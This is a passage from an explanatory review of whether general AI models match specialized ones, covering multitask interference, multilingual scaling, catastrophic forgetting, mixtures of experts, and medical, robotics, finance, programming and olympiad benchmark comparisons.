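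There is some evidence on the other side. When the performance frontier bends inward, as the edge of Levins's fitness set can, any fixed weighting of the tasks ends up near one extreme and misses the compromises in between. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* identifies a common failure of fixed weights, which it calls "gradient disagreement". *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes a method that beat both single-task training and specialized multi-task methods at recognizing two overlaid digits or pieces of clothing, though these are very small problems.

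Plain training is also faster and uses less memory, because most repair methods need a separate gradient for every task. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes the memory this takes as prohibitive for large language models, and instead resolves conflicts in one block of parameters at a time. In Xin and colleagues' tests, computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When they spent the same time on plain training of a network four times as deep, it did better at every trade-off between French and Chinese. For these tasks at least, enlarging the network worked better than changing how it was updated.

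### The curse of multilinguality

Limited capacity is easiest to study in multilingual models, because researchers can add languages one by one and measure each in the same way. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) while developing XLM-R, a Facebook model that learned by filling in hidden words in 100 languages. They tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another.

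Conneau and colleagues found that training a model on 15 languages instead of 7 improved accuracy, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. A model trained on 7 languages averaged 71.8%, while one of the same size trained on 100 averaged 67.7%. They called this decline the *curse of multilinguality* and attributed it to the shrinking share of the model's capacity available to each language.

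To test that explanation, they made the network wider as they added languages. The wider network with 30 languages matched the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 did not. Part of the remaining gap came from the vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word pieces the model can read. All three networks had vocabularies of 150,000 entries, so the one with 100 languages had far fewer entries per language. In a separate test, expanding the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised average accuracy by 2.8%, even though the rest of the network had to shrink to keep the total size the same.

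Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, separated the possible causes more carefully. They compared a model that translated only from English to Spanish with models of the same size that also translated into other languages, and measured

(loss of the two-language model − loss of the multilingual model) / loss of the two-language model.

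A negative value means interference. In one comparison, the 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data. Models with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference. At 176 million parameters the interference was gone, and at about 700 million the multilingual model was clearly better at Spanish than the specialist.

Performance on Spanish depended mainly on the model's size relative to the Spanish data and on how much of the training those data made up. The number of other languages hardly mattered. Splitting the same amount of additional text among 14 languages was no worse than using one, and slightly better when Spanish data were scarce. The other languages' similarity to Spanish also mattered little. French helped more than Chinese when there were only 118,000 Spanish examples, but the difference largely vanished with the full 15 million.

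These models had the same size and the same limit of 100,000 training steps, so the comparison is close to matched, and the larger generalists did better. The Spanish specialist probably ran short of fresh data. If a sentence pair averages 50 tokens, 100,000 steps would take it through its dataset more than 30 times. The generalist used those steps to train on new material in other languages, and some of what it learned carried over to Spanish.

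Some of the interference in earlier work may have come from a poor choice of mix. Developers often show small languages more frequently than their share of the data would imply, by drawing each language with a probability proportional to

(its share of the data)^(1/T).

Suppose a model is trained on two languages, one of which has 10% of the data. With a sampling temperature of T = 1, that language gets 10% of the training. With T = 5, a common choice, it gets 39%. Shaham and colleagues found that T = 5 made their larger models worse, and that 1 or 2 was often better both for languages with a lot of data and for those with little.

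### What it takes to add languages

Longpre and colleagues turned the curse into a formula. For a model with N parameters that trains on K languages, with D tokens of text in each, they fitted

loss = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β.

L∞ is the error that remains at any scale. The second term is the loss from limited capacity, and the third is the loss from limited data. The estimated value of φ was 0.11, so each added language makes the capacity problem slightly worse. The estimated value of ψ was −0.04, so each added language also slightly reduces the amount of text the others need, an effect called transfer.

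Setting the loss after an expansion equal to the loss before it gives the resources a model needs to serve r times as many languages without doing worse on any of them. The first row of the table is the published estimate for r = 4, and the other rows come from putting larger values of r into the same formula.

| Languages | Parameters | Total data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × | 1.4 × | 2.7 × | 3.8 × |
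| 10 × | 1.7 × | 5.3 × | 9.3 × |
| 100 × | 3.1 × | 28 × | 87 × |

The compute needed to train a shared model grows almost as fast as the number of languages it covers, so combining languages saves the developer little training compute. The number of parameters grows much more slowly. A shared model for 100 languages needs about three times as many parameters as a one-language model, while 100 separate models would need 100 times as many. But because the shared model is larger, each query uses about three times as much compute as a query to an equally good one-language model, so a specialist still costs less to run.

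Longpre and colleagues disagree with Shaham's team about whether similar languages interfere less with each other. They trained models of 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages and scored each pair, with zero meaning that the second language neither helped nor hurt. Most pairs interfered, but those that share a script interfered less, averaging −0.23 compared with −0.39 for those that don't. The difference between the two teams' findings may come from the tasks, since Shaham's team tested similarity only in translation from English. In those tests, similarity mattered somewhat when the language being tested had few examples.

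The negative averages also seem to contradict the transfer in the formula, probably because the pair scores combine transfer with the loss from fitting two languages into a model of fixed size. The formula separates the two effects and shows that transfer remains once the model grows.

### Forgetting

Developers usually train a model in stages, so it may learn one task long before another. Training on the later task can erase the model's ability to do the earlier one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This can happen even when the network has ample capacity for both.

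Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at zero. Task A needs x + y = 2, and its loss is (x + y − 2)². Task B needs x = 3, and its loss is (x − 3)². Setting x = 3 and y = −1 gives zero loss on both tasks. Training on A alone moves the two parameters equally, to x = 1 and y = 1. Training on B then moves only x, to 3. The sum is now 4, so the loss on A is 4, the same as before any training.

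If training alternates between the tasks instead, the loss on A after each turn at B falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25 and continues toward zero. The model reaches the setting that suits both tasks because it regularly returns to training on A. Forgetting therefore comes from lack of practice, much as Lenski's bacteria lost abilities they didn't use. The remedy is to keep some of the old material in the training data.

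*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the share of old material can be small. Any share above zero guarantees that the combined training still rewards every distinction the original training rewarded, but a share of zero does not. This result concerns what an ideal learner would keep, so developers can't use it to determine how much old text a real model needs.

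### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Much recent training is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. This could improve other skills, because planning and finding one's own mistakes are also useful in law or medicine. It could also harm them, because the model is no longer trained on anything else.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model did better at office tasks if it was also trained on code repair and command-line work, which gives some support to the hopeful view. But the model was trained on office tasks throughout, which would have helped it keep that skill. The result is evidence that training on code can help when added to training in another field, but we can infer little from it about a model trained only on code.

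*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* also notes that later training can degrade a model's abilities if the practiced tasks poorly match the ones that matter. Methods for repairing gradient conflict may not prevent this. Researchers designed them mainly for supervised learning, and their behavior in the reinforcement learning of language models is "largely untested", according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). A direct test would be to train copies of one model on mathematics alone, on code alone and on a broad mix, with equal compute, and then evaluate all of them in fields that none had practiced.

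### Mixtures of experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model adds capacity without proportionally increasing the computation per query. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. For example, a model with 10 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 2 billion each would hold 138 billion parameters, but if the router selected four experts at a time, it would use only 18 billion on any one token.

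This also reduces conflict between tasks. Training on a token updates only the shared parameters and the experts that processed it, so two tasks that use different experts can conflict only in the shared parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues would call this specialization recovered inside the network, and in that limited sense they are right.

Despite the name, an "expert" need not correspond to a field that people would recognize, because the router receives the text without a label such as "law" or "chemistry". One expert might handle punctuation in every field. The shared parameters still learn from all the data, so transfer continues, and the four experts that a legal question happens to use would not work on their own as a legal model. Switching off experts one at a time would show how specialized a given model is. If it were a bundle of specialists, losing one expert would ruin performance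 in one field and leave the others intact.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* treats a mixture-of-experts model as a single generalist because its parameters and router stay the same for every task. The paper's theory does not cover a model fine-tuned separately for each task, since its parameters differ between tasks.

### What a generalist needs to match every specialist

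The theorem that a generalist with no excess loss matches every specialist therefore covers both ordinary networks and mixtures of experts. The theorem holds because a model has no excess loss on a mixture of tasks only if it distinguishes any two situations that the mixture treats differently. The mixture contains every task, so the model also distinguishes any two situations that a single task treats differently, and it has no excess loss on that task either.

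The capacity that this takes is the number of distinctions the tasks require between them. The theory measures it by the entropy of the classes of situations that the model must tell apart:

I* = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of class c. Suppose a legal task depends on one yes-or-no fact and a chemical task on another, with both answers equally likely. Each specialist needs 1 bit. A generalist needs 2 bits if the facts are independent, but only 1 if both tasks depend on the same fact. Fifty fields with nothing in common would need 50 bits. Below I*, some loss is unavoidable. A larger model can reach I* more easily but can't lower it, and adding tasks can raise it.

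The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of every distinction it stores, but real models can store a fact and still fail to apply it. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the ideal parameters. An ideal specialist will also tie with the ideal generalist on the specialist's task.

A related theorem suggests what a generalist model loses when it is too small. If training favors simpler representations, which real training may do only loosely, the model keeps a distinction when its average benefit to prediction exceeds a penalty that depends on how evenly it divides the cases. If a distinction matters only in a field that makes up 1% of the training text, its average benefit is a hundredth of its benefit within that field. An undersized generalist should therefore perform about as well as specialists in large fields but worse than them on the finer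 points of small ones.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that a small share of the training may still be enough. Tiny language models trained on program code with all its brackets removed couldn't tell correctly bracketed code from scrambled code. When 10% of the code kept its brackets, the gap in prediction error between correct and scrambled code was 0.46, compared with 0.78 when all of it did.

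## General and specialized models compared at equal cost

An ideal generalist can match every specialist, but measuring how far real ones fall short requires comparing otherwise similar systems, and most published contests don't do that. For example, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a contest for simulated household robots. The team trained its own robot-control model, but GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, solved some tasks that the team's model could not. The final entry uses an agent built on Astra for 14 of the 100 tasks. We can't infer from this whether breadth helps or hurts, because the two systems differ in almost everything else too.

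Comparisons between general and specialized models often involve models that cost different amounts to make. Buyers want the best system available, whatever it cost, and few developers would train a second large model just for a fair comparison.

### What researchers can hold equal

Researchers can match models on parameters, training compute, data from the field, the cost of each answer or the effort spent on tuning, but rarely on all of them at once. Suppose two models of the same size learn law, one from legal text alone and the other from equal amounts of text in law and nine other fields. If both get the same compute, the generalist gets a tenth of the specialist's legal training, so giving it the same legal data takes ten times the compute. The specialist could easily win at equal compute, the comparison that suits a developer with a fixed budget, and lose at equal legal data, the one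 that suits a field that has run out of data.

An answer costs more to produce when the model is larger or writes more. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 534 exam questions that ask French medical students to assess scientific articles. Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, got 19% of them exactly right when it answered at once and 35% when it first wrote out its reasoning. A version four times as large got 37% when it answered at once. Comparing a specialist with a general model of the same size is therefore hardly fair if only the specialist writes out its reasoning.

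### Medical models and the general models they came from

Tuning effort can decide which model performs better. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* compared general and medical models at diagnosing disease from images and answering questions about the images. The table shows the generalists' average lead, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means the medical models led.

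| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side tuned | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| Only the generalists tuned, familiar kinds of image | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both sides tuned, unfamiliar kinds of image | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

The question figures are differences in the share of correct answers. The diagnosis figures are differences in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. "Familiar" images are of kinds the medical models had trained on, such as X-rays.

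To tune the models for diagnosis, the researchers trained only a small classifier on each model's output and left the model itself unchanged. On one set of chest X-rays, this raised the generalists' average AUROC from 0.504, barely better than guessing, to 0.845. On a set of eye photographs with only 364 training examples, the tuned generalists still averaged 0.779, compared with 0.759 for the best untuned medical model.

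When both sides were tuned, the generalists' lead in diagnosis was small enough to be due to chance, and their lead in answering questions was only just significant. Both tests used types of image that the medical models had not trained on. The table has no comparison in which both sides were tuned on image types the medical models had already trained on, where a specialist should have its best chance of winning.

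Bonzi and colleagues compared three medical language models with the general models they came from. Two of the medical models scored one percentage point higher than their base models, which was not a significant difference. The third, a medical version of Qwen3-8B, scored significantly lower than its base model, at 13% compared with 19%.

An older study, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024), found much larger differences in both directions. It used multiple-choice questions about patient cases from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). These are some of the results for medical versions of Llama, Meta's family of general models.

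| General base | JAMA, general | JAMA, medical | NEJM, general | NEJM, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 45.7% | 52.9% | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 65.0% | 66.4% | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 57.1% | 17.9% | 64.3% | 30.0% |

The medical version of Llama 2 shown here clearly beat its base model, while the large medical version of Llama 3 only matched its own. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that newer general models have already been trained on much of the medical text used to train specialists. The smallest model's performance probably collapsed because the extra training caused catastrophic forgetting. The collapse can't be a normal effect of specialization, since these were medical questions.

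In all these pairs, the medical model received all of its base model's training plus extra medical training, yet it seldom performed better. Extra medical training evidently adds little to a good general model unless it is done well. To measure how much breadth reduces peak performance, though, a researcher would have to give the general model the same amount of extra training on broader material.

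### Equal training compute

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, compared general and specialized training at equal compute, starting with general models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They trained other copies to specialize in law, medicine or accounting, using 8.4 billion tokens selected from the same text and repeated seven times, so all copies of a given size used the same compute. The general copy also trained on the legal pages, but only once.

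At every model size, the specialists assigned higher probability to the correct answers on Brazilian professional exams than the general copies did. This advantage grew with model size, although Malaquias Junior and colleagues had expected it to shrink because larger models have room for both general and specialized knowledge. In law, the 14-billion-parameter specialist beat its general counterpart's best result with 4.3 times less compute.

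This is good evidence that breadth lowers peak performance when the budget is fixed. The cause seems to be dilution, since only about a seventh of the general copy's extra training was on the legal pages. But the experiment only covers the last stage of training, because all the specialists began as general models. The medical and accounting specialists were also not very specialized. The web text contained so little on either subject that the researchers had to accept pages with relevance scores as low as 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting, on a scale from 0 to 5.

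A developer with a fixed budget must also decide when to stop training one general model and split it into specialists. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) estimates the best time to split using a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller training runs. From a total of 720 billion tokens, it used 340 billion to train one model with 1.3 billion parameters, then trained 16 copies of that model, each on a different cluster of web text. If the copies shared the remaining tokens equally, each got about 24 billion.

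On text from five fields, including law, mathematics and medicine, the specialists' *perplexity* was on average 9.33% better than that of a single model that spent the whole budget on general text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. The best plan combined general and specialized training, with almost half the budget going to shared training.

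The two sides had equal training compute and equal computation per token, but the 16 specialists have 21 billion parameters in total, so a mixture-of-experts model of that size would be a fairer comparison than a single small network. Results on question-answering tests also suggest that questions don't divide neatly by field. A system that drew on all the specialists scored 56.9, while the better of two systems limited to two specialists per task scored 55.9.

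Scale also affects how narrow the training text should be. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected pretraining text by its similarity to the tasks the model would face. The best strictness changed predictably with scale, and larger models did better with less strict selection, as earlier work had found for models of images and text. This seems to conflict with the growing advantage that Malaquias Junior and colleagues found for specialists. The difference may be that their models had already been trained on broad text, whereas a model in pretraining has not.

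### A small specialist or a larger generalist

Hospitals that run models on their own computers may care more about the cost of each answer than the cost of training, so a natural comparison for them is between a small specialist and a larger generalist. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight general Qwen models on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then blended each model's parameters with the original ones to preserve its ability to follow instructions. Another language model judged each blended model's answers against those of the next larger general model. In the table, a score of 0.5 means a tie.

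| Smaller model | Larger general model | Score before medical training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14 billion | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The 7-billion-parameter specialist nearly tied with a generalist twice its size, which costs about twice as much to run for answers of the same length. However, the larger generalists had no extra German medical training, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of specialization from the benefit of training in German. Larger models also improved less for the same amount of computation. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the gain in preference score over the original model fell from 63 percentage points per 10²⁰ calculations in the smallest model to 5 in the largest.

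Judges may overrate newly specialized models. The preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens of training, but accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. Doll and colleagues conclude that a model can sound like a medical expert before its medical knowledge improves, although with so few models the difference in timing just missed statistical significance.

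Relative gains can also mislead. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), an earlier paper by Doll and several of the same colleagues, reports that German medical training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter generalist about 3.5-fold. A rise from 10% to 35% would be a 3.5-fold increase, but the specialist would still usually lose. The training and blending also made the model wordier and prone to mixing languages.

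With much more data, a specialist can overcome a larger gap in size. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained on an additional 500 billion tokens of code. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama matched the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming tests. It also beat models trained only on code from the start, so its general training had helped.

### Robots that learn one task or many

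Robot data are expensive because people usually have to demonstrate each task by remote control, so pooling data from different robots is attractive, even though their cameras, arms and controls differ. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) trained a 35-million-parameter model on data from nine kinds of robot arm. On four of five small datasets, it beat the model that the dataset's creators had trained on that dataset alone.

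The small generalist performed worse than a specialist with the same design where a single robot already had plenty of data. A generalist with 55 billion parameters closed the gap. The table gives success rates for two large datasets, one of which the researchers tested at both Stanford and Berkeley.

| Test | Specialist, 35 million | Generalist, 35 million | Generalist, 55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
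| WidowX robot, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX robot, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The large generalist had almost 1,600 times as many parameters as the specialist and had also learned from images and text on the web, so the comparison shows only that scale can make up for breadth. A fairer test on the Google robot compared two models with 55 billion parameters, one trained on that robot's data and the other on the pooled data. At that size, breadth made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where the specialist succeeded 62% of the time and the generalist 61%, but it raised success from 27% to 76% on skills found only in another robot's data.

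The most careful test is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which trained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. It compared this model with single-task models of the same design, each trained on only the demonstrations of its own task from that set. People scored 1,800 trials on real robots without knowing which model was in control.

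Without further training, the generalist performed about as well as the single-task models in simulation and worse on real robots under normal conditions. An error in scaling some of its training data may have hurt its performance. After fine-tuning on one task, it did better than the single-task models overall. The difference was clear on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed.

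The fine-tuned models also needed fewer demonstrations. On new simulated tasks, they matched single-task models while using less than 30% of the data. On the real-world task of setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the data beat a single-task model trained on all of it.

The pretrained model and the single-task models did not have equal training compute. Pretraining used 48,000 batches of 2,560 examples, or about 123 million examples. Fine-tuning on a real task took another 9.6 million, compared with 32 million for a single-task model. Fine-tuning therefore uses 22.4 million fewer examples per real task, which offsets the pretraining after six tasks. Simulated tasks need less training either way, so it takes 26 of them. This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the 1,700 hours of demonstrations.

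A fine-tuned generalist is a specialist, so the Toyota results support general pretraining more than they support using one model for everything. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence claim that a single model with about 5 billion parameters made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes without task-specific training, about as well as specialists fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. They labeled each training recording with its speed, quality and mistakes so that the model would not average good and bad technique. They could then prompt it for fast, careful work.

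This is a developer's account of its own product. The training data also included recordings of robots controlled by specialist models already trained with reinforcement learning. The generalist learned partly from these specialists, as did the one in *SEAgent*, and might not have reached their level without them.

### Data, size and similarity

In these comparisons, generalists do best when data from the field are scarce. When data are plentiful, a specialist has less to gain from other fields, and general training can even make a model worse. Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe a 2021 study of models trained on text and then on code. It found that training on text first saved compute when code was limited but could hurt performance when there was more code.

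Larger generalists trail specialists of a fixed size by less, as was the case for both the robot arms and the multilingual translation models. But specialists also improve when they are built on a larger base model. In German medicine and Brazilian law, specialization helped larger models at least as much as smaller ones by some measures. A larger general model may therefore outperform today's specialists but not the specialists that could be built from it.

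Similarity between tasks matters most for skills that a model has no direct data on. *Open X-Embodiment* reports that removing the WidowX data from the large generalist's training cut the Google robot's success rate on skills from that dataset from 76% to 43%. Its success with unfamiliar objects and surroundings fell much less, from 61% to 54%. Data from the other robots could not fully replace demonstrations of the missing skills.

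## Fields where general models have overtaken specialized ones

In medicine, finance, programming and mathematics, specialized AI systems led for a time before general models passed them on prominent tests. None of these tests was a matched comparison, so they can't measure how much breadth reduces peak performance. In programming, a specialized system has since retaken the lead, and in medicine, researchers disagree about whether specialized or general models lead.

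### Medical exams

Specialists had a clear advantage when language models were small. Models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, which learned from biomedical papers, did better on medical text than general models of the time, as Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) recall in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*

In March 2023 Google announced Med-PaLM 2, a version of its general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical questions. Google's paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), reports a best score of 86.5% on the main test, MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Also in March 2023, Nori, King and colleagues found in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 beat the first Med-PaLM with plain prompts and no medical fine-tuning.

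In November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2% without changing its parameters. Their method, Medprompt, changes only what the model reads and how a program combines its answers:

- For each exam question, a search program finds similar questions in the benchmark's training set and adds them to the prompt as worked examples.
- GPT-4 writes the reasoning for those examples in advance, and the researchers discard any explanation that reaches the wrong answer.
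- GPT-4 answers the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

The error rate was 9.8%, 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%. The method is not specific to medicine, and the researchers also used it on exams in law, accounting and other subjects.

The comparison was uneven because nobody tested Med-PaLM 2 with Medprompt, the method used to prompt GPT-4. Med-PaLM 2 had its own elaborate prompting method, which generated 11 answers with reasoning, used them to produce 33 revised answers, and took a vote among those. This raised the main version's score from 79.7% with five fixed examples to 85.4%, a gain of 5.7 points. GPT-4 started slightly higher, at 81.4% with five fixed examples, and Medprompt added 8.8 points, bringing it to 90.2%. The same gain would have brought Med-PaLM 2 to 88.5%, still behind GPT-4, but Medprompt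 might have helped it more or less than that.

Differences in prompting can decide a contest this close. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that medical models beat their general counterparts significantly more often when researchers optimized the prompt only for the medical model. Even seemingly trivial changes in format could change the result. Medprompt also gave GPT-4 some specialized help, because its worked examples came from medical training questions like those Google had used to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2.

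Later results made this dispute less important. The scores below are from Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*.

| System | Type | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | General | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini, with web search | Medical | 91.1% |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | General | 96.0% |

Google's Med-Gemini, a specialized medical model, briefly regained the lead from general models. OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model trained to reason at length before it answers, then beat it without special prompting. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's score.

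### Clinical tools in 2026

Medical exams no longer separate the best systems. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 319 questions about medical guidelines, and every model got between 311 and 318 right. Recent studies therefore use questions doctors ask at work to compare general models with dedicated tools such as OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on the medical literature.

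Two of these studies reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in a medical journal, describes one by researchers at NYU Langone. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and a similar tool from UpToDate. The general models did better on two public benchmarks and on 100 real clinical questions, where three physicians rated each answer without knowing its source.

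OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It argued that the general models had trained on the benchmarks' answers. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their relevant interests. The complaint about benchmarks applies less to the 100 real questions, which two outside experts considered the most compelling part of the study.

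Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found OpenEvidence ahead of newer general models. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions from their own specialties. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 on source quality. Many comparisons were ties, and physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 in 38% of the comparisons between the two.

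Although Feng and colleagues don't work for OpenEvidence, the company ran the survey and supplied the questions. About 1% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from a public benchmark. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU researchers had taken their real questions from an institution's version of ChatGPT. Each side therefore won on questions from its own users, and the two groups of users may ask about different kinds of problems.

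Medical systems took the top two places on the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, which comes from neither camp. Its 1,536 items are based on Chinese-language materials, and an answer earns points for each correct step but none if it contains a dangerous error. The medical model Baichuan-M4 earned 56% of the points, and OpenEvidence earned 45%, barely ahead of the general model Kimi-K3. The ranking also varied by task. OpenEvidence came first when a system had to notice the problem in a laboratory report unprompted, but seventh when the case stated the question. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class because they tested only two.

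Narrower tests also give mixed results. In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger general model Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma classified specific disorders better than nearly all the general models, but it scored 82% on plans for managing a patient's care, where the general model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96%.

General models have thus overtaken specialized ones on medical exams, but not in the market for clinical reference tools. A tool like OpenEvidence offers more than medical knowledge. One pediatrician told Spichak that he gets better answers from it partly because its layout suits clinicians and it cites references.

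### Finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, presented its own language model in *BloombergGPT* (2023). The model had about 50 billion parameters, and its developers assembled a 708-billion-token dataset that combined general text with news, company filings and Bloomberg's private archives. *FinGPT* (2023), from a rival open project, puts the training cost at $2.67 million and reports that BloombergGPT beat earlier models by a wide margin on tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and answering financial questions.

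GPT-4 came out the same month as BloombergGPT. Li, Chan and colleagues later compared published results and found that GPT-4 did much better on questions that required calculations from financial reports, while BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies.

Finance is the weakest of the four cases because outsiders could make only part of the comparison. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) lists five public financial tasks and 12 internal ones on which Bloomberg tested its model. Private data should help most on the internal tasks, but nobody outside the company can test GPT-4 on them. Outsiders also can't run BloombergGPT against current models, because Bloomberg hasn't released it.

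BloombergGPT learned from a lot of general text, so it wasn't a narrow specialist either. Its decline is better evidence about the effects of age and scale than about the effects of breadth. *FinGPT* points out that financial models go out of date quickly as markets change and are expensive to retrain.

### Competitive programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a general model with a specialist, both developed by OpenAI. The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of the general model o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then hand-designed a procedure for choosing which solutions to submit.

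The procedure split each problem into its scored subtasks. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs and a set of test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on those inputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later tried o3, a newer general model, on the same problems without this machinery. It sampled about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

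| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice of programs | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection needed | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, simple selection | 50 | 396 |

During training, o3 learned some of what the engineers had built by hand. When answers were hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with the fast program's before submitting the fast one.

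Specializing o1 into o1-ioi did improve its performance. On the contest site Codeforces, which rates programmers much as chess federations rate players, o1 had a simulated rating of 1,673. Extra training on code raised this to 1,807, and the full hand-built procedure raised it to 2,214, a total gain of 541 points. The next general model, o3, reached 2,724, another 510 points higher.

Researchers soon returned to hand-built strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues combined a hand-built strategy with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems.

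By September 2026, a specialized system had the most impressive result in competitive programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra fine-tuned for programming contests. During the 2026 olympiad it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised by the organizers, and it used up to 760 advanced chips.

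Much of the specialist's skill came from a general model. Ficek and colleagues trained it on solutions written by GLM-5.2, a form of distillation. With one attempt at each of the 2025 problems, the specialist scored 59.4%, while GLM-5.2 scored 66.0%. For the live contest, they used a compressed version of the specialist that scored only 52.8%, because it ran 3.7 times as fast and could make more attempts.

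Its success therefore depended heavily on writing hundreds of programs per problem, submitting a varied selection and using the scores to improve the next round. GLM-5.2 did better with a single attempt and might have won with the same procedure, but Ficek and colleagues don't report a 2026 result for that combination.

### Mathematics

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth a total of 42 points. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

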